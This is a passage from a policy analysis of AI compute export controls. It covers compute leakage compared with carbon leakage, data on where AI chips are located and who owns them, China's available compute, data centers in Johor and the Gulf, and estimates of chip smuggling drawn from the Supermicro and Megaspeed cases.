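Forty units of compute spread over many sites are less useful to a frontier developer than 40 units in one place. *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, explains that chips training a frontier model must exchange data with extremely low delay, so many of them must be in one place. Suppose the run in the example needs 60 units at one site. It was possible before the control, but afterwards the largest site has only 25 units, so the run can't go ahead there even though 40 percent of the compute came back.

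Rhodium Group notes that running a finished model (inference) usually doesn't require such concentration. The 15 unseen units could therefore still serve customers, run a stolen model or train small, specialized models.

A developer could try to split a large run among several cloud companies so that none of them notices it. Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen reporting threshold would make this very hard. Each new generation of models has typically needed about ten times the compute of the last. If officials set the threshold just above the current generation, a developer training the next one would need more than ten companies to keep each share below it. Few companies have that much capacity to rent, and the developer would have to hide the project from all of them. This argument assumes the companies can share enough information to spot the pattern.

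It also assumes that training across scattered chips remains inefficient. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that recent advances could let developers train at frontier scale without large data centers, though developers still prefer big clusters. Sastry and colleagues had raised the same possibility, but added that such training would probably still require enormous resources.

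Efficiency gains gradually weaken the controls. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, so a scattered stock of chips that can't train today's best model may be able to train its equal a few years later. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may therefore affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does.

### The comparison with carbon leakage

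Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy. When one country taxes carbon emissions, some production moves to countries without the tax. The carbon leakage rate is the resulting rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. In economic models it is usually well below half, so most of the cut is not offset, and studies of carbon prices already in force have often found little or no leakage. But governments have often given free permits to industries exposed to foreign competition, which partly explains the low leakage.

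Research on pollution havens, countries that attract dirty industry through weak environmental rules, similarly finds that strict rules shift some trade and investment. But whole industries rarely leave because of them, since wages, skills, transport and closeness to customers usually matter more than the cost of compliance. Data centers also need cheap power, land and good connections, so a country without these has little to offer a developer, even if its rules are lax.

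Some carbon leakage happens without any factory moving. If one region burns less oil, the price falls and other regions burn more. Chips work in a roughly similar way, because Nvidia can sell other buyers the chips it may not ship to China. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) expected that the AI Diffusion Rule might not reduce total chip shipments much. They thought buyers would build more in top-tier countries and large American cloud companies would take over some of the demand elsewhere. These chips would go to buyers the rule-makers trusted, so the shift would be leakage in the sense used here only where those buyers rented them to developers the control was meant to exclude.

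The analogy with carbon leakage does not hold for supply. A steelmaker that leaves a country with a carbon tax can buy a furnace from many suppliers and escape the tax. An AI developer that leaves China or the middle tier will usually still want chips from a handful of companies within reach of American law. The United States can also extend its controls to the country the developer moves to, as it did when it added a license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026. A government that taxes carbon can tax imports too, but it has no comparable control over foreign factories. These differences should make compute leak less than carbon.

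Other differences work the opposite way. A carbon tax raises the cost of production, whereas a near-ban can leave a Chinese developer with no lawful supply of the best chips at any price, so it may pay a very large premium to get computing power another way. It can also move its work over a network far faster than a manufacturer can build a plant. And compute scattered over many sites can't do what a large cluster can, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. So no one can sensibly apply a leakage rate from the climate literature to chips.

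### The dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule

In early 2025, analysts debated whether middle-tier countries would respond to caps by turning away from American technology altogether, a form of flight that involved no Chinese company.

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that access tiers would move development, arguing that the rule would create an artificial shortage in about 150 countries and push them toward supply chains independent of the United States, with closer technology ties to China. It named Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as able to invest in alternatives. It also predicted that the shortage would be uneven, because under the 25 and 7 percent limits an approved company would concentrate on about three large markets and leave little for the rest.

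CSIS doubted that countries would simply choose China. It described a "Third Way" in which several middle-tier countries would publicly go along with Washington while slowly building a modest technology base of their own, with specialized chips for particular industries instead of copies of Nvidia's best. CSIS thought the rule would hold only as long as complying cost less than switching, alternative chips stayed too inefficient to compete even in the middle of the market, and China's AI industry developed no faster than the United States expected. In the location model, these conditions help determine when leaving American technology becomes cheaper than staying.

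CSIS also saw an incentive to publish models. Because the control on model weights exempted published models, a developer in India could avoid it by releasing its model to everyone. But most middle-tier developers would have to rent the compute for such a large run, and CSIS noted that a cautious cloud company might refuse them because they couldn't prove in advance that they would publish the result. CSIS thought a shift toward smaller, efficient open models was more likely, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek supplying many of the models that others built on. That shift would be hard to detect in data on chips, because a developer who adapts a downloaded Chinese model may need very few chips.

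Rhodium Group shared the concern about open models. It thought the rapid adoption of DeepSeek's model had already weakened the assumption that American models would be the world's default. It also pointed out that the United States could attach conditions to its chips only while no competitor offered similar chips with fewer conditions, which depended on Chinese chip factories being too busy with domestic orders to export.

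Defenders of the rule thought conditional access would spread American security standards before China had chips to spare. To be approved, a company in the middle tier would have had to protect model weights, vet its staff and keep Chinese equipment out of its supply chain. Most countries would probably accept these terms, because they wanted AI data centers soon and could not wait for a domestic industry. Rhodium Group compared this with 5G mobile networks, where Chinese suppliers had spread widely before Washington began pressing other governments to exclude them.

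Patel and colleagues reject the argument that Huawei and China could use the rule to gain influence abroad. They also defend an apparent loophole that still let Chinese companies such as ByteDance rent large amounts of compute from American clouds. They read this as deliberate, because Washington can easily cut off a company that depends on American clouds. Their argument is close to the 2023 case for easy access, except that here the dependence provides leverage as well as oversight.

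Rhodium Group reports that proponents also replied that the limits on where approved companies could put their compute matched what those companies were already doing, since well over half of the world's AI compute was in the United States. If so, the limits could hardly have driven much development away at first. They would have affected the few companies with unusually large plans abroad. Patel and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would bring it up to the limit there and that Oracle's would take it far over.

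The critics had a stronger case about the long run than about 2025 or 2026. CSIS itself accepted that Huawei could not fill the gap in the short term, and expected some of the demand from Southeast Asia to go to Australia, a top-tier country with plenty of energy and about three gigawatts of planned data center capacity. The tiers would then have moved compute toward a trusted ally, which is the reverse of regulatory flight. For the longer run, Rhodium Group suggested watching Chinese investment in data centers abroad. Huawei was already building data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, but in early 2025 none of them had the hardware to run AI applications.

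## Location data: where AI computing power stands

The United States' share of the world's AI chips has grown since 2022, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends using public records. Nobody keeps a full register of AI chips, so these estimates are the best available data. If access tiers were scattering AI development around the world, the American share should have fallen. But Chinese developers now get a large part of their compute from abroad.

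### Four ways of counting

The group's oldest dataset lists clusters, which are large sets of AI chips that work together at one site. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that about three quarters of the listed performance was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. The list depends on what companies and governments disclose, and in March 2025 it covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. This holds for the amount of compute in China but not necessarily for China's share, since the list also omitted most American chips.

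A newer dataset relies less on disclosure. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, mounting the finished silicon so that it can go into a server. Customs records can therefore show roughly where the chips go next. After adding the chips that China makes itself, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, adds that the United States took 78 percent of the new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip is only about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

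According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the first half of 2026 accounts for more than a third of all the compute sold since 2022, and the American share of the compute sold before then works out to a little under 70 percent. That share has since risen to 78 percent, so compute has become more concentrated in the United States.

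The amount of compute going to other countries can grow even as their share falls. The total grows so fast that if their share had fallen from 31 to 22 percent within a single year, the amount they received would still have risen by about three quarters. Officials concerned about the quantity of compute outside the United States therefore have more to monitor each year.

Customs data is also an imperfect guide to where chips are, because chips can leave a country after they arrive. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded sending to China.

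The third dataset covers who owns AI chips. Researchers estimated how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon had sold, then divided them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter, most of it in chips Google designed. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, and their share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

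| Count | What it covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, May 2025 | Known large clusters, by location | About 75% | 15% |
| Imports since 2022 | Chips by destination, plus Chinese production | 72% | About 10% |
| Imports, first half of 2026 | New compute only | 78% | – |
| Owners, end of 2025 | Chips from five makers, by company | 71% (five hyperscalers) | Just over 5% |

For the fourth dataset, researchers use satellite images and building permits to measure individual data centers. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It is the best source on the very large sites that frontier training needs, but it would miss a few thousand chips in an ordinary office park.

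The location data does not support the idea that American allies have gained much from the tiers. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute below 5 percent. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than one Indiana site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea, which would all have been in the top tier of 2025, had no publicly reported major AI cluster in operation.

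### Location, ownership and use

Oracle, an American company, owns a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that serves ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Counts of Chinese-owned chips and counts of chips in China both exclude it, and customs counts record it as an ordinary Malaysian import.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but cautions that most frontier developers do not own the ones they use. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, an American AI cloud company, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. About 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to "sovereign AI" projects, which foreign governments support in the national interest, but Epoch AI finds that companies seem to own most of these projects, rather than states.

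Use is the hardest of the three to measure. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute does not go to the top labs, so chip imports are weak evidence of frontier training. A model's nationality is also weak evidence of where the machines running it are located. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. For example, an American data center might run a Chinese model for American customers. This is not leakage in the sense used here, because the tiers were never meant to prevent it.

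### A tally of the compute available to China

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, is the most complete attempt to combine the three maps for one country. It adds the chips inside China to the chips abroad that Chinese companies can use remotely, for a total of about 2.8 million H100e.

| Source of the compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
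|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 |

The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. Successive export controls changed which chips Chinese buyers could get. Before October 2022 they could buy Nvidia's A100, then for a year the slightly weakened A800 and H800, and then the H20, which had about 15 percent of the computing power of an H200. Chinese companies bought nearly 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, equivalent to only about 224,000 H100s in computing power. That figure understates the H20's value for running finished models, which depends heavily on memory,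 because the chip had plenty of memory.

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestic compute, based on its chips' advertised speeds. The estimates of smuggled and rented compute are far less certain. Both come from simulations that draw repeatedly from ranges of plausible inputs. One smuggling case that became public during the work raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The largest uncertainty in the rented compute is the size of the Oracle cluster in Johor.

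A separate ChinaTalk article also reached about 2.8 million H100e, by working backwards from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their customers. The two authors compared notes only after finishing. The ranges are so wide that such close agreement is partly luck, and ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. A reader of the article pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with the tally's 1.8 million H100e inside China. It's unclear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips.

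The tally also explains why published estimates of China's share differ so much. ChinaTalk takes the world stock to be about 20 million H100e, a figure from Epoch AI. China's share of it depends on how many rows one is willing to add:

| What counts as Chinese compute | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese chip makers | 1.37 million | 7% |
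| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first row is close to the "just over 5 percent" in the ownership data, which covers the same kinds of chips. China's share more than doubles by the last row, though no facts are in dispute. The 14 percent figure is better for measuring what Chinese companies can use today, and the 9 percent figure is better for what they could keep using if Washington cut off every foreign data center.

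More than a third of the compute in the tally is outside China. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this compute for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. The reader who cited the speech objected that latency between China and a foreign data center should not prevent training, which seems right. Training needs fast links among the chips, but a slow connection to the engineers in Beijing matters little. Splitting the compute among many sites and landlords would be a more serious obstacle. Chinese rules on sending users' data abroad, which the reader thought were the bigger barrier, might be one too.

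These figures are already becoming outdated. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a later Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. Those chips represent more computing power than all the legal purchases in the tally. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. If the report is right, the Chinese government was the immediate obstacle to importing the largest known stock of chips near China, and a count of chips by location would not show this.

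### Johor

Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed only on a small scale in 2022. Operators who wanted to serve customers in Singapore went to Johor, where they could get land and electricity more easily. Johor's data center growth began before the first American chip controls, and some of it would have happened without them.

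Johor has since become one of the fastest-growing data center regions in the world, which is the strongest sign of dispersal in the location data. Import figures suggest, very roughly, that Singapore and Malaysia took in $13 to 15 billion worth of Nvidia chips in the first four months of 2026, most of which went on to Johor. That was about 13 percent of Nvidia's sales at the time and enough to fill data centers drawing 0.5 to 0.7 gigawatts. The data center that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in late 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At that ratio, Johor's new capacity could hold some 250,000 to 350,000 such chips.

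It is less clear who uses the chips. Nvidia says that almost all its sales to Singapore and Malaysia go to companies headquartered in the United States. Even if that is true, export control officials can learn little from it about the end users, because American companies can serve Chinese customers. Oracle's cluster, for example, serves ByteDance. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the AI Diffusion Rule, the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich said that the Malaysian company YTL Power was building a site for a large Nvidia cluster across the street from a data center that the Chinese company GDS operated, also with YTL. Goodrich called such arrangements red flags. They are a reason to inspect the sites, but the data centers' proximity is not evidence that a Chinese developer uses the Nvidia chips.

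Overflow from Singapore and flight from the controls would put data centers in much the same places, but the tenants should differ. If the controls were the main cause, Chinese developers would be renting large clusters of the newest chips, which they cannot buy at home. If overflow were a sufficient explanation, most of the capacity would serve banks, shops and app users in the region. The ByteDance cluster fits the first pattern, but it could also be there to serve the company's huge number of users in Southeast Asia. Malaysia's advantage over China and the Gulf gives some support to the controls as a cause. Until November 2026, non-Chinese companies could import advanced chips into Malaysia without a license.

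### The Gulf

Since 2023, exporters have needed a US license to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, so large clusters could be built there only with Washington's approval.

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and operate with several American companies. It includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. In Saudi Arabia the company Humain planned up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Another company, DataVolt, signed an agreement for a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom, a new city on the Red Sea, with the first 300 megawatts due in 2028.

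Epoch AI's cluster data lists all of these as planned, with very rough estimates of their size. It estimates that the full Abu Dhabi campus would have about 20 million H100e by 2030, as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach nearly 2 billion H100e by the end of 2030, and the campus would hold about 1 percent of it. Global growth may well slow, which would raise the campus's share, but construction of the campus may slow too.

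Both countries accepted conditions. The Emirates promised to align their security rules more closely with American ones to prevent diversion, and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those they build at home. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Each allowance comes to nearly 90,000 H100e, less than half a percent of what the full Abu Dhabi campus might eventually hold. American companies operating there need licenses for their own chips, so the US government can approve the campus in stages and stop if it is dissatisfied. Neither side appears to have published the detailed terms, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reporting requirements are.

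CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, favored continued partnership with both Gulf countries on secure data centers, but with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the American lead in AI compute. Physical danger has been the more immediate problem. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, an Iranian drone hit an Amazon data center, and Iran's military threatened Stargate UAE by name.

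### Power, permits and the cost of delay

The data centers in Johor and the Gulf have possible explanations other than export controls, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues tried to estimate the financial effect of some of them. Their model estimates the value of a hypothetical data center to its owner over twelve years of operation, plus the value of the business afterwards. The data center draws 100 megawatts, uses GB200 chips and belongs to a hyperscaler that pays for it from its own cash flow. The model assumes that each chip earns $10 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time. The researchers ran it for ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, the Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia.

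In the United States such a site would be worth about $10 billion. The largest threat to that value, among the outside factors they considered, is delay:

| Change to the American site | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 441 |
| Six-month delay | 353 |
| No state tax incentives | 338 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |

Chips and other computing equipment make up most of a site's cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land and labor help less than one might expect. Countries differ in how long a company waits between approval and first operation, mostly for electricity. The wait is about 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The Emirates rank first, with a site worth 3.5 percent more than the American one, and Germany ranks last.

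Speed should account for only about $120 million of the Emirates' roughly $350 million lead, since a three-month delay costs the American site $178 million and the gap between the countries is two months. The rest must come from other factors in the model, such as taxes or operating costs. The ranking could also change easily. In a long war that delayed construction by a year and raised insurance and building costs, the Emirates would fall to sixth place, nearly 8 percent behind the United States. A further year's delay in American projects would drop the United States from second place to fifth.

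The most important omissions for the question of leakage are Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and China. The listed inputs also include no export license, so the model is a useful baseline for where a company would build if it could get chips everywhere on the same terms. It ranks the Emirates first even without export controls, which suggests that ordinary commercial motives could draw American companies there.

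The model also implies that a six-month licensing delay at a site in the Emirates would erase the country's whole advantage, if the delay cost about as much as it would in the United States. A company that applied while the site was still under construction might lose nothing. By this estimate, slow licensing can redirect investment even when officials approve every application.

The researchers acknowledge the model's limits. Much of the relevant data is private, and they trust the trends more than any single number. Demand matters more than anything on the list, since 5 percent more revenue would raise the value of the American site by 8.5 percent. If chip rents fell sharply, electricity prices would matter more to the decision. The researchers also note that a 100-megawatt site is no longer big enough for frontier training. Developers of the largest clusters may care more about finding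 several gigawatts in one place than about the average wait.

### Whether frontier training has spread

On the evidence so far, AI computing power has not moved to less monitored jurisdictions. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* sorts the training compute of notable models by the developer's country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it in data up to August 2026. Sorting by developer would not reveal an American or Chinese model trained in Johor, Malaysia. Data on individual sites fills part of that gap. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in Memphis in August 2024. The current record holder, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is also in Tennessee.

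Under plans from 2025, Colossus 2 would have about 1.4 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rented compute could still matter a great deal to China's developers, who have far less to work with at home. If any leading model has been trained offshore because of the tiers, it is most likely a Chinese one, but confirming whether this has happened requires evidence about particular companies and contracts.

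The Gulf is the most likely place for this to change, though perhaps not soon. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Stargate UAE would have about 2.5 million H100e, with completion around 2029. By then, the largest single site would have more than 8 million H100e even if the record grew only half as fast as it has since 2024. The full Abu Dhabi campus could be large enough for frontier training in 2030 if its operators connected it as one cluster, but it is not yet clear whether they intend to.

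## Smuggled chips: court cases, trade records and estimates

Counts of chips by location or owner leave out most of the chips that reached China illegally, and nobody knows how many there are. Prosecutors have described a few smuggling schemes in detail, and customs and procurement records contain traces of others. From this evidence, researchers estimate that smugglers brought between 190,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Most of the evidence comes from two cases, and neither has yet been tested at trial.

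### Supermicro

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025. The paperwork named that company as the user, but prosecutors say it secretly sent many of the servers to China without a license.

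The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought. Prosecutors give a value for the servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went there, about a fifth of all the purchases. Elsewhere in the indictment, in a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), they say that the company could not have stored or used so many servers and that most went to China. That would mean more than $1.25 billion worth in total, but prosecutors have not itemized it.

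Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set up thousands of non-working replica servers for inspectors, first for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025 and later for a visit by the US Commerce Department. The real servers had allegedly left for China by then. If this is true, officials can't rely on counting machines in a foreign warehouse unless they also check that the machines work.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is the strongest evidence so far that the scheme existed, but it does not prove the $2.5 billion figure or anyone else's guilt. Liaw pleaded not guilty. His trial was set for March 2027, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling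 scheme* (2026), but prosecutors have since revised the charges.

Supermicro itself faces no charges. An investigation led by its board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, but Gerut notes that the company released few details and had received a federal grand jury subpoena. Taiwan also indicted nine people in August 2026, reportedly including two Supermicro employees, for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid illegal server exports to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

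### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia cataloged servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Some or all of the other roughly 50,000 are suspected of having gone to China.

So far, the 50,000 figure is only the difference between two counts. Some of the chips may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed may have sold some lawfully to other companies in the region. If Nvidia finished its catalog before November 2025, later imports would also add to the gap. None of these explanations obviously accounts for 50,000 chips worth about $1.7 billion, but nobody has publicly traced the chips to China.

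American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, as Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Singapore is separately investigating whether the company made false declarations when it bought servers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Ownership could matter as much as the missing chips, because if Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, the company would have needed a license even for chips that never left Malaysia.

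On December 8, 2026, prosecutors connected the two cases by charging Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company, with conspiring with Liaw and Chang to divert Supermicro servers. They say he financed purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the shipments to China. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) calls the case the most direct link so far between Megaspeed and illegal diversion. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive had told Congress that he had seen no evidence of such diversion. Nvidia has delayed a quarterly financial report while it examines possible export control violations.

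| Person or company | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sun | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Liaw | Pleaded not guilty and awaits trial |
| Chang | Faces charges, at large |
| Shao | Faces charges, at large |
| Supermicro | Faces no charges, blames "three rogue individuals" |
| Megaspeed | Faces no charges, says its business is lawful |

### How Epoch AI reaches 660,000

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the compute inside China and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China. It combines two estimates of the same quantity, one based on chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China.

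The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out known failed attempts.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | About 28,000 | About 28,000 |
| Total, as published | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of the total compute, partly because many of the chips in both cases were B200s, each of which counts as more than two H100s.

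Epoch AI then discounts the list, because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may not have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers arrived. For Megaspeed, where it had only press reports, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips arrived. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, assuming a median accuracy of 80 percent.

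A smaller case shows why such discounts make sense. At typical prices, the $160 million smuggling network that Gomes cites would have handled about 6,400 chips. Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025) reports that the owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty in the case. Epoch AI counts only 1,776, the number that had reached China according to the plea deal.

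Epoch AI then adjusts for undetected smuggling. It assumes that reporters and officials have detected about 25 percent of smuggled compute, and divides the discounted total by that rate. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell controlled chips. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. For 2025 it widens the range of sellers and allows for larger volumes during the months when the US government had blocked H20 sales. It also adds chips that buyers import directly, assuming that about 82 percent of all smuggled chips pass through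 resellers.

If 75 sellers sold an average of 1,600 chips each in a year, they would sell 120,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000. The number of sellers is uncertain by a factor of four and the volume per seller by a factor of almost 60. The resale estimate therefore depends mainly on the volume per seller, which reporters have observed for only a few sellers. The estimate's median is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

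Epoch AI combines the estimates by averaging simulated results from both, with more weight on the diversion estimate because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, closer to 700,000 than to the more heavily weighted 530,000, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging draws from them pulls the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, but the narrower interval overstates the gain in precision if both estimates share the same mistakes.

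### How much depends on the detection rate

Epoch AI calls the unknown share of undetected smuggling the biggest source of uncertainty on the diversion side. A median of 530,000 H100e at a detection rate of 25 percent implies that the list of cases, after discounts, comes to roughly 132,500. Dividing this figure by other detection rates gives very different totals:

| Share of smuggling detected | Compute smuggled through 2025 (H100e) |
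|---|---|
| 10% | 1,330,000 |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 33% | 400,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 |

The table's estimates of the compute smuggled into China range from almost three times the 460,000 H100e it had bought legally, in the top row, to little more than a third of that amount, in the bottom row. Every row uses the same cases. Epoch AI gives the upper end of its detection rate range as 80 percent in one place and 60 percent in another, but this matters much less than the lower end, because halving a low detection rate adds far more chips to the estimate than halving a high one.

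The 25 percent detection rate is based partly on an analogy. Epoch AI considers chip smuggling more like tax evasion and corporate fraud than like the drug trade, and according to the figures it uses, investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. A company's invoices can expose years of sales, while a drug seizure may reveal little about earlier shipments. This is a sensible reason to expect a higher detection rate than for drugs, but it is little help in choosing between 25 and 50 percent.

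If 25 percent of smuggled compute was detected, about 400,000 H100e went unnoticed, nearly three times the total in the Supermicro case. The undetected chips could have entered through hundreds of small operations, or through a few large ones that investigators have yet to find or announce. Large operations involve more invoices, employees and unusual orders, so they should be easier to detect. If they carry most of the volume, as the known cases suggest, the share of compute detected could be well above 25 percent even if most smugglers have escaped notice. But officials were scrutinizing both Megaspeed and Supermicro long before the public knew much, and other inquiries may still be secret.

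Epoch AI also says it is almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. Its diversion estimate alone doesn't justify that much confidence, because a skewed distribution with the published median and interval has about a fifth of its probability below 300,000. The confidence comes largely from adding the resale estimate.

The December charges also complicate Epoch AI's list, which treated Megaspeed and the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case as separate because Megaspeed seemed to have other suppliers. They may well be separate companies, but prosecutors now say that people in the Supermicro scheme also bought servers for Megaspeed. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's announcement, mentions an order of more than 1,000 servers. At eight chips per server, a common design,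 that would be about 8,000 chips, a tenth of the Supermicro total.

Epoch AI double-counted chips only if the same ones appeared in both Megaspeed's imports and the Supermicro purchases. If all the missing Megaspeed chips were also among the Supermicro purchases, the list's total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. No public evidence suggests an overlap that large.

### Three estimates from much the same evidence

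Two earlier estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but fall within its interval. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its model covers small lots that shell companies buy from resellers and large lots that go to cloud companies acting as fronts. As a rough check, CNAS counted 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips on three online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two brokers can advertise the same chips.

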